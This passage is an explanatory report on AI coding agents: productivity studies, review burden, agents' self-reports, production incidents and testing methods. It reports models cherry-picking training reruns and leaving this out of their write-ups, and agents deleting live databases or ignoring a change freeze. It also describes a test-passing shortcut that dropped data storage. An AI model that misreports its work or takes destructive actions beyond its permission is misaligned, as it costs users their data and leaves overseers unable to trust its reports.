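Yang and colleagues compared written instructions with a check that sends an agent a message naming the rule it has just broken. Some projects in the study require contributors to run certain tests before submitting. GPT-5.3-Codex ran them in 1 of 25 runs without help, and in 2 of 26 when the researchers copied the requirement into its instructions. With the check, it ran the tests in all 27 runs in which it received the message. The same kind of message was less effective at enforcing bans on AI contributions, with Sonnet 4.6 withdrawing its work in 7 of 30 runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

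A message from a check is still an instruction, though it comes at a better moment and identifies a specific mistake. The researchers' check was also unusually good because it always identified the right rule. To enforce a ban, the harness or the project's website has to block the submission. A harness can also block edits to the payment code, and a short script could insert "// @tracked" into every function without involving the model.

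No script reliably checks whether a model has kept the code easy to read or fixed the same bug elsewhere, so engineers have to rely on instructions, training and human review. Using a rough automatic check as a training reward can lead to reward hacking.

Retraining has the broadest effect but takes too long to fix an urgent fault, so OpenAI dealt with GPT-5.5's goblin habit by adding a line to the Codex prompt. A line like that can remain in the prompt after it stops being useful, because the next model may not have the habit and may respond to the line differently. Anthropic's engineers now keep an instruction in their own CLAUDE.md to apply model-specific changes only to the model they were written for.

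## Checking agents' work and its effect on developers' speed

An engineer who gives an agent a task still has to explain it, check the result and sometimes redo the work. The agent saves time only if this takes less time than doing the task by hand.

### The cost of an imperfect agent

The average cost in the engineer's time is

cost = a + r + (1 − p) × d

Here a is the time to ask, r is the time to review the result, p is the chance that the result is good, and d is the time to redo the work after rejecting it. The formula leaves out the time the agent spends working, because the engineer can do something else meanwhile.

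Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, asking takes 5 minutes, and redoing a bad result takes the full 60. With a 15-minute review, the engineer spends 20 minutes on every attempt, so the agent saves time only if more than 20/60, or a third, of its results are good. A 40-minute review raises that to three quarters:

| Review time | Share of results that must be good |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | More than 17% |
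| 15 minutes | More than 33% |
| 25 minutes | More than 50% |
| 40 minutes | More than 75% |
| 55 minutes | The agent cannot save time |

Review time varies a lot between tasks. An engineer can check a new page layout by looking at it, but to check a change to a tax calculation, they may have to work through the same rules they would need to write it themselves.

So far the review catches every bad result. If it misses a share m of them, and each missed fault later costs F minutes, the formula becomes

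cost = a + r + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × d + m × F]

Suppose 70% of the agent's results are good. If a 15-minute review caught every bad result, the average time per task would be 38 minutes, 22 less than doing the task by hand. But if the review misses a third of the bad results, one patch in ten goes into the program with a fault. If each of those faults takes five hours to find and repair, the average rises to 62 minutes, slightly more than by hand. With a 40-minute review that missed nothing, the average would be 63 minutes. The engineer's own code would have some faults too, so the comparison should include only the additional faults from using the agent.

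Engineers notice straight away that the quicker review saves them 25 minutes, but the missed fault may take months to appear, and a colleague may have to deal with it.

### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known attempt to measure the overall effect is METR's randomised trial from early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and for nearly every task a random draw with even odds decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

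Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

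Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up took 9% of their time, which would be about 11 of the 119 minutes, so checking alone does not account for the slowdown.

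Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from their result. They found evidence that the size of the projects and the developers' familiarity with the code both contributed to it, and thought that AI might well speed people up on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The models they tested are also several generations old, so the 19% figure may not hold for current ones.

### What the follow-up found

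METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that its data were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. The table gives METR's (2026) estimates, with negative numbers meaning that tasks took less time with AI:

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval |
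|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so either group might have gained nothing. But the main problem was who took part and which tasks they offered. More developers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

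For example, suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the others. This saves 4 of 20 hours, or 20%. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 1 of 14 hours, or 7%.

The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

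METR thinks that its estimates probably understate the benefit and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this partly on conversations with participants, but its first trial showed how wrong such impressions can be. METR calls its data only very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown, because the missing developers and tasks distort the results.

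Both estimates in the follow-up point towards a speedup, so anyone who cites it as confirming the slowdown has misread it. The blog article *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) notes that the follow-up did not establish an 18% gain either, although some posts claimed it had.

### Evidence from companies

Experiments that take AI away from developers have become harder to run, so much of the newer evidence comes from company records. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites three earlier experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI. The less experienced developers gained most. METR's first trial, by contrast, involved experts working on code they knew well.

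The most detailed record from 2026 comes from a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

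To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Starting to use AI accounted for about 12%, and the rest came with continued use. The remaining growth reached all developers at once in early 2026. It might have come from better models or from something unrelated to AI, so AI's total effect could be between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

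Even the lower figure is uncertain. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, and the more productive ones may have used it more. Two stricter methods gave estimates of about 14% and 18% for the average effect of adoption, but neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But a count of pull requests does not measure how useful the changes were, and the company offered unusually good conditions, with no limit on spending for AI tools. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, a cost that a formula counting only minutes leaves out.

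Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the estimated increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the slowdown METR found on mature projects, although the company's newer code also used more modern technology.

A study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, which He and colleagues cite, found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most. Some of that increase may be because engineers use AI more when they have more code to write.

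Surveys are less encouraging, though METR's trial is a reason to treat them with caution. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by Atlassian, which sells software for development teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output.

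The largest claims concern AI companies themselves. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate measures research progress, which depends on much more than how quickly people write software.

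### More code for the same reviewers

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company made up the difference mainly with automated AI review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
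|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, about 11 had no human review. In the later period there were 310 for every earlier 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, a ninefold increase. People wrote more reviews with comments, roughly 65 compared with 39, but the number of pull requests without any human comment quadrupled.

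He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, these crude measures would miss security holes, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. An approval without a comment isn't necessarily careless, since a good small change may need none.

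Open-source projects also show less reviewer attention per line of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research repositories between early 2024 and mid-2026. By the end of that period, the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. The number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its starting level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the others. These figures suggest that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spreading them over nearly three times as much code. The fall in comments on pull requests without traces of AI could mean that AI-written code had drawn reviewers' attention away from them, or that some of them contained undetected AI-written code.

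Some of the extra burden comes from how people use agents. Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) complained that authors took too little care over AI-written changes before submitting them, and that pull requests were larger and more numerous. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveyed 239 practitioners, describes code review as an unwritten agreement in which contributors make their changes easy to review and reviewers give scarce attention in return. When an author submits an agent's patch without reading it, the review time r in the formula shifts from the author to someone else.

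### Understanding code that an agent wrote

A reviewer has to understand code to judge it, and people used to gain much of that understanding by writing it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent writes the code. They had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. Some, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

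The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Then everyone answered 12 questions about their own program, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a particular line changed. The agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which researchers conventionally call a large difference.

In the last part, all the students had to add features, including a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent scored slightly higher, but they had started from more complete programs. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse at extending them.

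Students who pasted the task description into the prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. These habits may not be the cause, since those students may already have been less interested. Nobody had told the students they would be asked questions, and a professional who expects to maintain a program might read it more closely. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model, but a better one might not improve understanding, since its users would have even less reason to look at the code.

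Code that its author understands poorly is not necessarily harder for someone else to maintain. In a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues (2026), cited by He and colleagues, developers took over code that others had written with AI help. The experiment found no sign that this code was harder to maintain. This may be because the new developers would have had to learn the code either way. A team loses more when the original author can't explain the code, because an author who wrote it without AI would have known why each line was there.

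### Whether agents report their work accurately

An agent usually ends a task with a short summary of what it did. If engineers could trust these summaries, they could spend their review time on the work the agent flagged as doubtful.

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 70 are good. It reports success on those 70 and on 15 of the 30 bad ones, and reports a problem with the other 15. The engineer can send those 15 back without reading them, but has to check all 85 reported successes to find the 15 faulty ones.

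*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI in which the written reports were seriously misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training a model. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's produced none.

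Their write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would score well by chance. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described the new methods at length without making clear that these had little effect or came from existing work.

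Owen and Bye do not claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. They conclude that a person would have to check all the research carefully, which reduces the benefit of using AI for it. Their evidence comes from two models on one very difficult task, where an honest report would have meant admitting failure. Anthropic's figure of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work suggests that reports on ordinary jobs are more accurate, though the two tests are too different to compare directly.

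Some statements in an agent's report are also much quicker to check than others. An engineer can confirm that the tests pass by running them, but confirming that the same bug occurs nowhere else may take as long as the original search.

### From faster coding to faster delivery

Writing code is part of the work between a request and a released feature. If coding takes a third of the total time and an agent halves that third, the total time falls by only a sixth, provided everything else takes as long as before.

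Pull requests may take longer to get through review if agents produce them faster than reviewers can check them. Suppose a team opens 20 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 25. If agents double the number opened to 40, the team can merge only 25, a quarter more than before. The other 15 join the queue each week, and after a month a new pull request waits more than two weeks for review.

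*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found this kind of bottleneck in records from 718 companies. Coding assistants and agents both made developers more productive at writing code, but only part of that gain carried through to the companies' software output. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites similar results for 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. The data don't come from an experiment, so other changes at the companies may have contributed.

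A team can clear the review queue by hiring reviewers, reviewing less thoroughly or letting software approve some changes. The company that set the doubling target relied mainly on automated review and merged about twice as many pull requests per developer. But pull requests took longer than before to get from the first saved change to the merge, and the queue for reviews with written comments never returned to its earlier speed.

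## Failures of AI-written code and coding agents in production

When review misses a fault in a patch, users will probably find it next. Production is the live version of a program, with its real users and data. An agent can do harm there by writing faulty code that people release, or by acting on the live system directly, for instance by deleting a database. Tests and reviewers can catch faulty code before its release, but a deletion has usually happened before anyone can review it.

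### A missing name in released code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, trace a fault of the first kind in Firecrawl, a popular open-source tool for collecting text from websites. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, changed a function so that it passed on a setting called cache. Much simplified, the result looked like this:

```python
async def generate_text(url, max_urls=None):
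    return await fetch_text(url, max_urls=max_urls, cache=cache)
```

Nothing defines cache, so Python stops with an error whenever a program calls the function. One test that called the function would have exposed the error. A maintainer removed the setting 42 days later. The repository's history doesn't record how many users ran into the error.

Other faults in the same study do no visible damage. In Microsoft's data-formulator project, GitHub Copilot wrote code that inserted a user-supplied table name directly into a database command, which could let an attacker add their own commands. The code stayed in the project for several weeks, and ordinary users would have had no error to report.

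### How an agent deleted a course platform

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), is a first-hand account of the second kind of failure. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers courses in data and machine learning, and wanted to move another of his websites to Amazon's cloud service. He planned to move it gradually and switch visitors to the new version only when everything worked.

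Grigorev decided that the new site would share the platform's infrastructure, to avoid the trouble and cost of two set-ups. Claude Code advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware. He managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that creates or destroys servers, networks and databases to match a written description. Its "plan" command lists the changes it would make, and "apply" makes them. A passage quoted in dsr12 (2026), *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, shows that Grigorev let Claude Code run both commands instead of going through the plan himself.

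Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a set-up mistake on a new laptop. Terraform depends on a record of what it manages, and if that record is incomplete or outdated, it can misidentify what belongs to a project. Claude Code eventually ran Terraform's "destroy" command on a description that covered both DataTalks.Club and the new site. The command deleted both, including a database with two and a half years of course records, and the snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day.

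Grigorev overruled good advice and skipped checking the plan, and the agent ran a destructive command without establishing what it would destroy. Some commenters blamed Grigorev alone, because the plan step exists so that somebody can check it. Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describes a chain of small decisions that each sounded reasonable. Using separate infrastructure, checking the plan or storing a backup elsewhere might each have prevented most of the damage.

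### Agents that mistook one system for another

In a similar accident in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, along with the backups attached to the same storage. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor code editor, did this with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the nine-second accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

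TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent found mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It treated the volume as part of staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway's chief executive stepped in to help restore data, but ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says a full reconstruction was expected to take weeks.

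When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it listed the checks it had skipped and the rules it had broken. Much of this explanation comes from that reply, which is weak evidence of the cause because models can describe their own workings incorrectly, as Anthropic found when it asked Claude how it added two numbers. The deletion itself is much better established. Crane also blames Cursor and Railway for failures that made the accident possible. A customer who has lost data has a motive to blame suppliers, but a single request that deletes a database and its backups is dangerous whoever sends it.

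Other agents have made comparable mistakes:

- In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although the user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes (Fortune (2025) describes the case). The freeze evidently did not stop the agent from running commands.
- In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups recovered only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.
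- In September 2026, an agent deleted 48,000 files after mishandling Windows junctions, which are folders that really point to other folders. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports the accident.

In most of these cases, the command worked as designed but on the wrong target. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. It doesn't count the jobs that agents completed safely, so it shows that such accidents recur but not how likely they are.

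### Linking an outage to AI

If an online shop's checkout starts rejecting the discount code "SUMMER SALE" and the owner suspects that AI-written code is the cause, an engineer first has to find the line responsible and confirm that undoing it ends the problem. The engineer can then use the repository's history to find the patch that added the line. To show that an agent wrote the patch, the engineer needs a label in that history or a record of the agent's session, and many developers keep neither. Even a patch labeled as an agent's may contain lines that a person edited.

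An agent's own actions can be easier to trace if the hosting company logs every command and the account that sent it. Either kind of record can show that AI played a part in a particular failure, but it is harder to know whether a person would have avoided it. Finding out whether agents' changes fail more often than people's requires comparing many changes by both.

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. A fault in the aviation agency's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and the companies also said there was no evidence of either, though jokes and conspiracy theories filled social media (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech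 outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Microsoft also said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents".

Outsiders cannot check Microsoft's denial. The other companies ruled out a link and an attack, but that does not settle whether a person or AI wrote the code that failed. Still, nobody has produced evidence that AI wrote it, so there is no basis for counting these outages as failures of AI-written code.

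AI may have contributed indirectly to problems with some of the National Security Agency's systems. It had recently helped find serious security holes in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that installing them had stopped some of the agency's systems from restarting properly. The agency described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. If Clayton is right, AI helped prompt the fixes, but that doesn't mean it wrote faulty ones.

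Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. Because a defect can cause an outage long after it is installed, a month's outages may have little to do with how much AI-written code a company released that month.

### AI-written code in public repositories

Comparing code across many projects avoids having to judge one outage at a time, but researchers still have to identify which code AI wrote. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) used code that developers' own comments attributed to AI, then filtered it in several rounds. The researchers matched each piece of AI code with up to two pieces that people had written before AI tools were common, from the same repository, in the same programming language and usually of similar length. The comparison covered 36,855 AI-written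 fragments and 7,471 whole files.

Across 77 measures, most structural differences between the AI and human code were small or absent. An automatic scanner raised fewer warnings about the AI code, 10.0 per thousand lines compared with 13.6 for the human code, but the most serious warnings were about equally common. The AI code also had less duplication between files, 13% compared with 27%. These results are more favourable than those from the experiments with unedited agent code, perhaps because developers had corrected the AI's work before saving it.

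AI-written and human code needed similar amounts of further work in the first week, but over 30 and 90 days, developers returned to the AI code more often and were slightly more likely to fix it. A minority of the changes accounted for most of the extra work.

A later edit may add a feature, so it doesn't prove that the first version was faulty. The human code was also older, and if a project now develops faster, all its new code will change more often, whoever wrote it. But developers made smaller changes with AI and used it less in the 30 days before a release. If they were keeping it away from risky work, the comparison makes AI look safer than it would be if it did the same work as people.

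Liu and colleagues identified AI-written changes from labels in the repositories' histories, such as an agent's email address or a line naming the agent as co-author. They found 302,579 of these changes in 6,299 repositories and scanned the affected files before and after each one. About 9% of the changes introduced at least one problem, but 89% of the problems were style and maintainability issues, such as unused variables. Only about 0.5% of the changes introduced an error of the kind found in Firecrawl.

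AI tools removed slightly more style problems than they added, but they introduced about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. A manual check of 99 warnings found that about 86% were real problems.

Liu and colleagues did not measure human changes in the same way, so their figures can't be used to compare AI with people. Both studies also leave out AI code that nobody labelled as such. Scanners can detect undefined names, but they can't detect when code breaks a shop's own rules, such as one allowing spaces in the middle of discount codes.

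### Faster and less stable delivery

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, studies whole teams. It distinguishes throughput (how quickly changes reach users) from instability (how often those changes fail or need urgent repair). A team can do well on one and badly on the other.

DORA's latest annual survey (2025) found that greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput and lower stability. The throughput result reversed the 2024 finding. That year, each 25-percentage-point increase in AI use was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to Dubach in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*.

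DORA's wording suggests that AI causes both effects, but the evidence is a survey of nearly 5,000 people. DORA says it compares what two otherwise similar people would report if one used AI more (quoted in RedMonk, 2025). But heavy AI users may differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as working on newer products that change faster.

DORA published another report in May 2026, on the financial return from AI. It describes an initial dip in productivity lasting one to three months, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). In the report's financial model, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI, as 7ynk3r (2026) notes in *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*. These figures are not measurements from any team.

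### What engineering leaders report

Surveys published in 2026 give much more alarming numbers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, describes one from October, which the research firm Coleman Parkes carried out for Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. Qodo, which sells code review software, and New Relic, which sells monitoring, have published similar results:

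| Company behind the survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies | 81% had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months |
| Qodo | 500 engineers and engineering leaders at US companies | 89% had at least one AI-related production incident |
| New Relic | Technology leaders | 78% reported more incidents with AI-generated code |

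Each company sells a remedy for the problem its survey describes, so it has a reason to choose questions that make the problem look large, though the answers may still be true. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) also reports on the Undo survey, so it isn't separate confirmation. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026) is the company's own account of its figures, and New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) is that company's own account of the figures in the third row.

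A question about "at least one" incident also produces high percentages at large companies even when failures are rare. Suppose a company releases 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months and each has a 0.17% chance of causing an incident. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9983¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

So Undo's 81% is consistent with about one in 600 AI-assisted changes causing trouble. To judge whether that is bad, we would need the same figure for changes people wrote without AI.

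Undo's respondents also said their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. These are managers' estimates of other people's time, and without comparable figures from before AI they don't show that debugging has increased. More usefully, 79% said their releases were no faster than before AI. InfoQ reports that only 28% of respondents to Atlassian's October survey had noticeably less friction in their work. These answers are reasonable evidence that many teams are disappointed, but weak evidence of how often AI-written code fails.

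Some widely shared figures have even less support. The claim that AI writes 41% of all code has no sound basis. Dubach traces it to Emad Mostaque, who applied a GitHub statistic about Copilot users to all developers. Dubach prefers an estimate of 26.9% from DX, a company that measures developers' work. The difference matters when people assign blame for outages. If AI-written code caused 30% of a company's incidents, it would look safer than human code if it made up 41% of the code, and slightly more dangerous if it made up 27%.

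### More changes or worse changes

A company can have more failures because it releases more changes, because a larger share of them fail, or both:

failures = changes released × share that fail

A study by He and colleagues examined a company whose pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number. Suppose a company released 100 changes a month and 5% of them failed. If its output grew by the same factor and its failure rate rose to the 6% in DORA's model, its monthly failures would rise from 5 to 18.6. Of the 13.6 extra failures, 10.5 would have occurred at the old rate because there were more changes, and the higher rate would account for the other 3.1.

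At the company, the share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise, which roughly suggests that volume can matter more than a decline in quality.

Records from Faros AI seem to show the opposite. Under heavy AI use, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and monthly incidents by 57.9%, according to Velosa. If both figures were calculated from totals, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half (1.579 / 3.427 is about 0.46), yet Velosa also cites a 16.2% rise in the rate of merging. Faros may have averaged the ratios of individual teams, so a few teams with very few pull requests could have a large effect. The 242.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much more likely a typical change is to fail.

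7ynk3r attributes almost identical numbers to DORA's May report, so the figures probably come from the same Faros records. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* makes clear that the often-quoted 98% rise in merged pull requests is a Faros result, though people sometimes cite it as DORA's.

Any rate per change is hard to interpret when changes get larger. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew by 74%, so a typical pull request would contain 74% more faults even if the number of faults per line stayed the same.

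Both *Who Finishes the Job?* and the matched repository study found some evidence that individual AI changes need more repair than human ones. But the problem may not be getting steadily worse. CircleCI, which sells automated testing software, examined more than 22 million test runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that success rates on projects' main code had recovered from a five-year low and that developers were repairing failures sooner. These are test failures, many of which never reach users, so they don't show how outages changed. To measure outages, a company would have to record who or what wrote each released change, how large it was, and whether its engineers later found that it caused an incident.

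## Ways of making agents' work more dependable, and their limits

Teams can catch more of an agent's mistakes before release and limit the damage from the ones they miss. Better training rewards would also help, but only the model's developer can change those.

### Running every earlier test

Pan and colleagues traced most of the difficulty of building on agents' work to tests left failing, and they recommend running the tests from all earlier tasks after every agent change. A development team that does this only has to retire tests for behaviour it has deliberately changed.

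In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how much an outside check helps over a long series of changes. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Within each chain, agents built on their own earlier code, and hidden tests graded every request without showing the agent the result. Averaged over ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. Some of that drop comes from the small risk of failing each request adding up over 20 requests.

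After each failed request, the researchers then told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. This raised the share of completed chains to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. But the agents were repairing code without knowing what was wrong with it, so the share of chains with a regression also rose, by 3 to 9 points. In a separate experiment with two models, telling the agent once which tests had failed helped as much as about three rounds of saying only that verification had failed.

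Agents also break less working code when they know which tests to run. *TDAD* (2026) describes a tool that finds the existing tests a change could affect and lists them for the agent. With a small open model on 100 tasks, the share of previously passing tests that broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%.

Somebody still has to write the tests, and agents are unreliable at it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had agents write tests for 619 issues and ran those tests on tens of thousands of patches already known to be correct or wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. If 70 of 100 patches were correct, its tests would accept about 35 correct patches and 3 wrong ones, and reject the other 35 correct ones. In one case, its test for a web server required an error message when a setting was empty, which nobody had asked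 for. The researchers had removed the easiest issues, so the tests would probably do better on everyday work.

Passing tests can also be out of date. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) found that agents look for tests to update by running them and seeing which fail, so they overlook tests that still pass but no longer describe what the program should do. Missing tests are a problem too. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests.

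### Review by a second model

A second model can review every patch within minutes, which no team of people could do. It doesn't need tests, and it can comment on problems they don't cover, such as confusing names. It adds less if it overlooks the same faults as the other checks.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But suppose that 15 of every 100 faults are of a kind that neither reviewer recognises, and that each also misses 5 of the other 85 at random. Each reviewer still misses 20%, but together they miss just over 15%. In general, if each misses a share m and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

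m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.2, this gives 4% when ρ is 0, 12% when ρ is 0.5 and 20% when ρ is 1. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family will be closer to the 20% end, because they share training data and are given only the code, without a separate statement of what it should do.

The measurements support the worry about shared errors. When *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave 150 code samples to five models, none found anything in 19 of them. A second model's comments mostly added false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair,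 so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The study is small, and Song could not verify all of its records.

Reviewing is also hard for a single model. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), review tools identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised in their comments. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge finished work, half of it wrong, and their verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven of the models accepted most of the wrong code, and the other three rejected about half of the correct code. The wrong code had already got past the agent that wrote it, so it contained few obvious mistakes. These results are a good reason not to replace a person's approval with a model's. A model's objection can still be useful, especially if it includes an input that makes the program fail, because anyone can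 try that input.

### Choosing among several attempts

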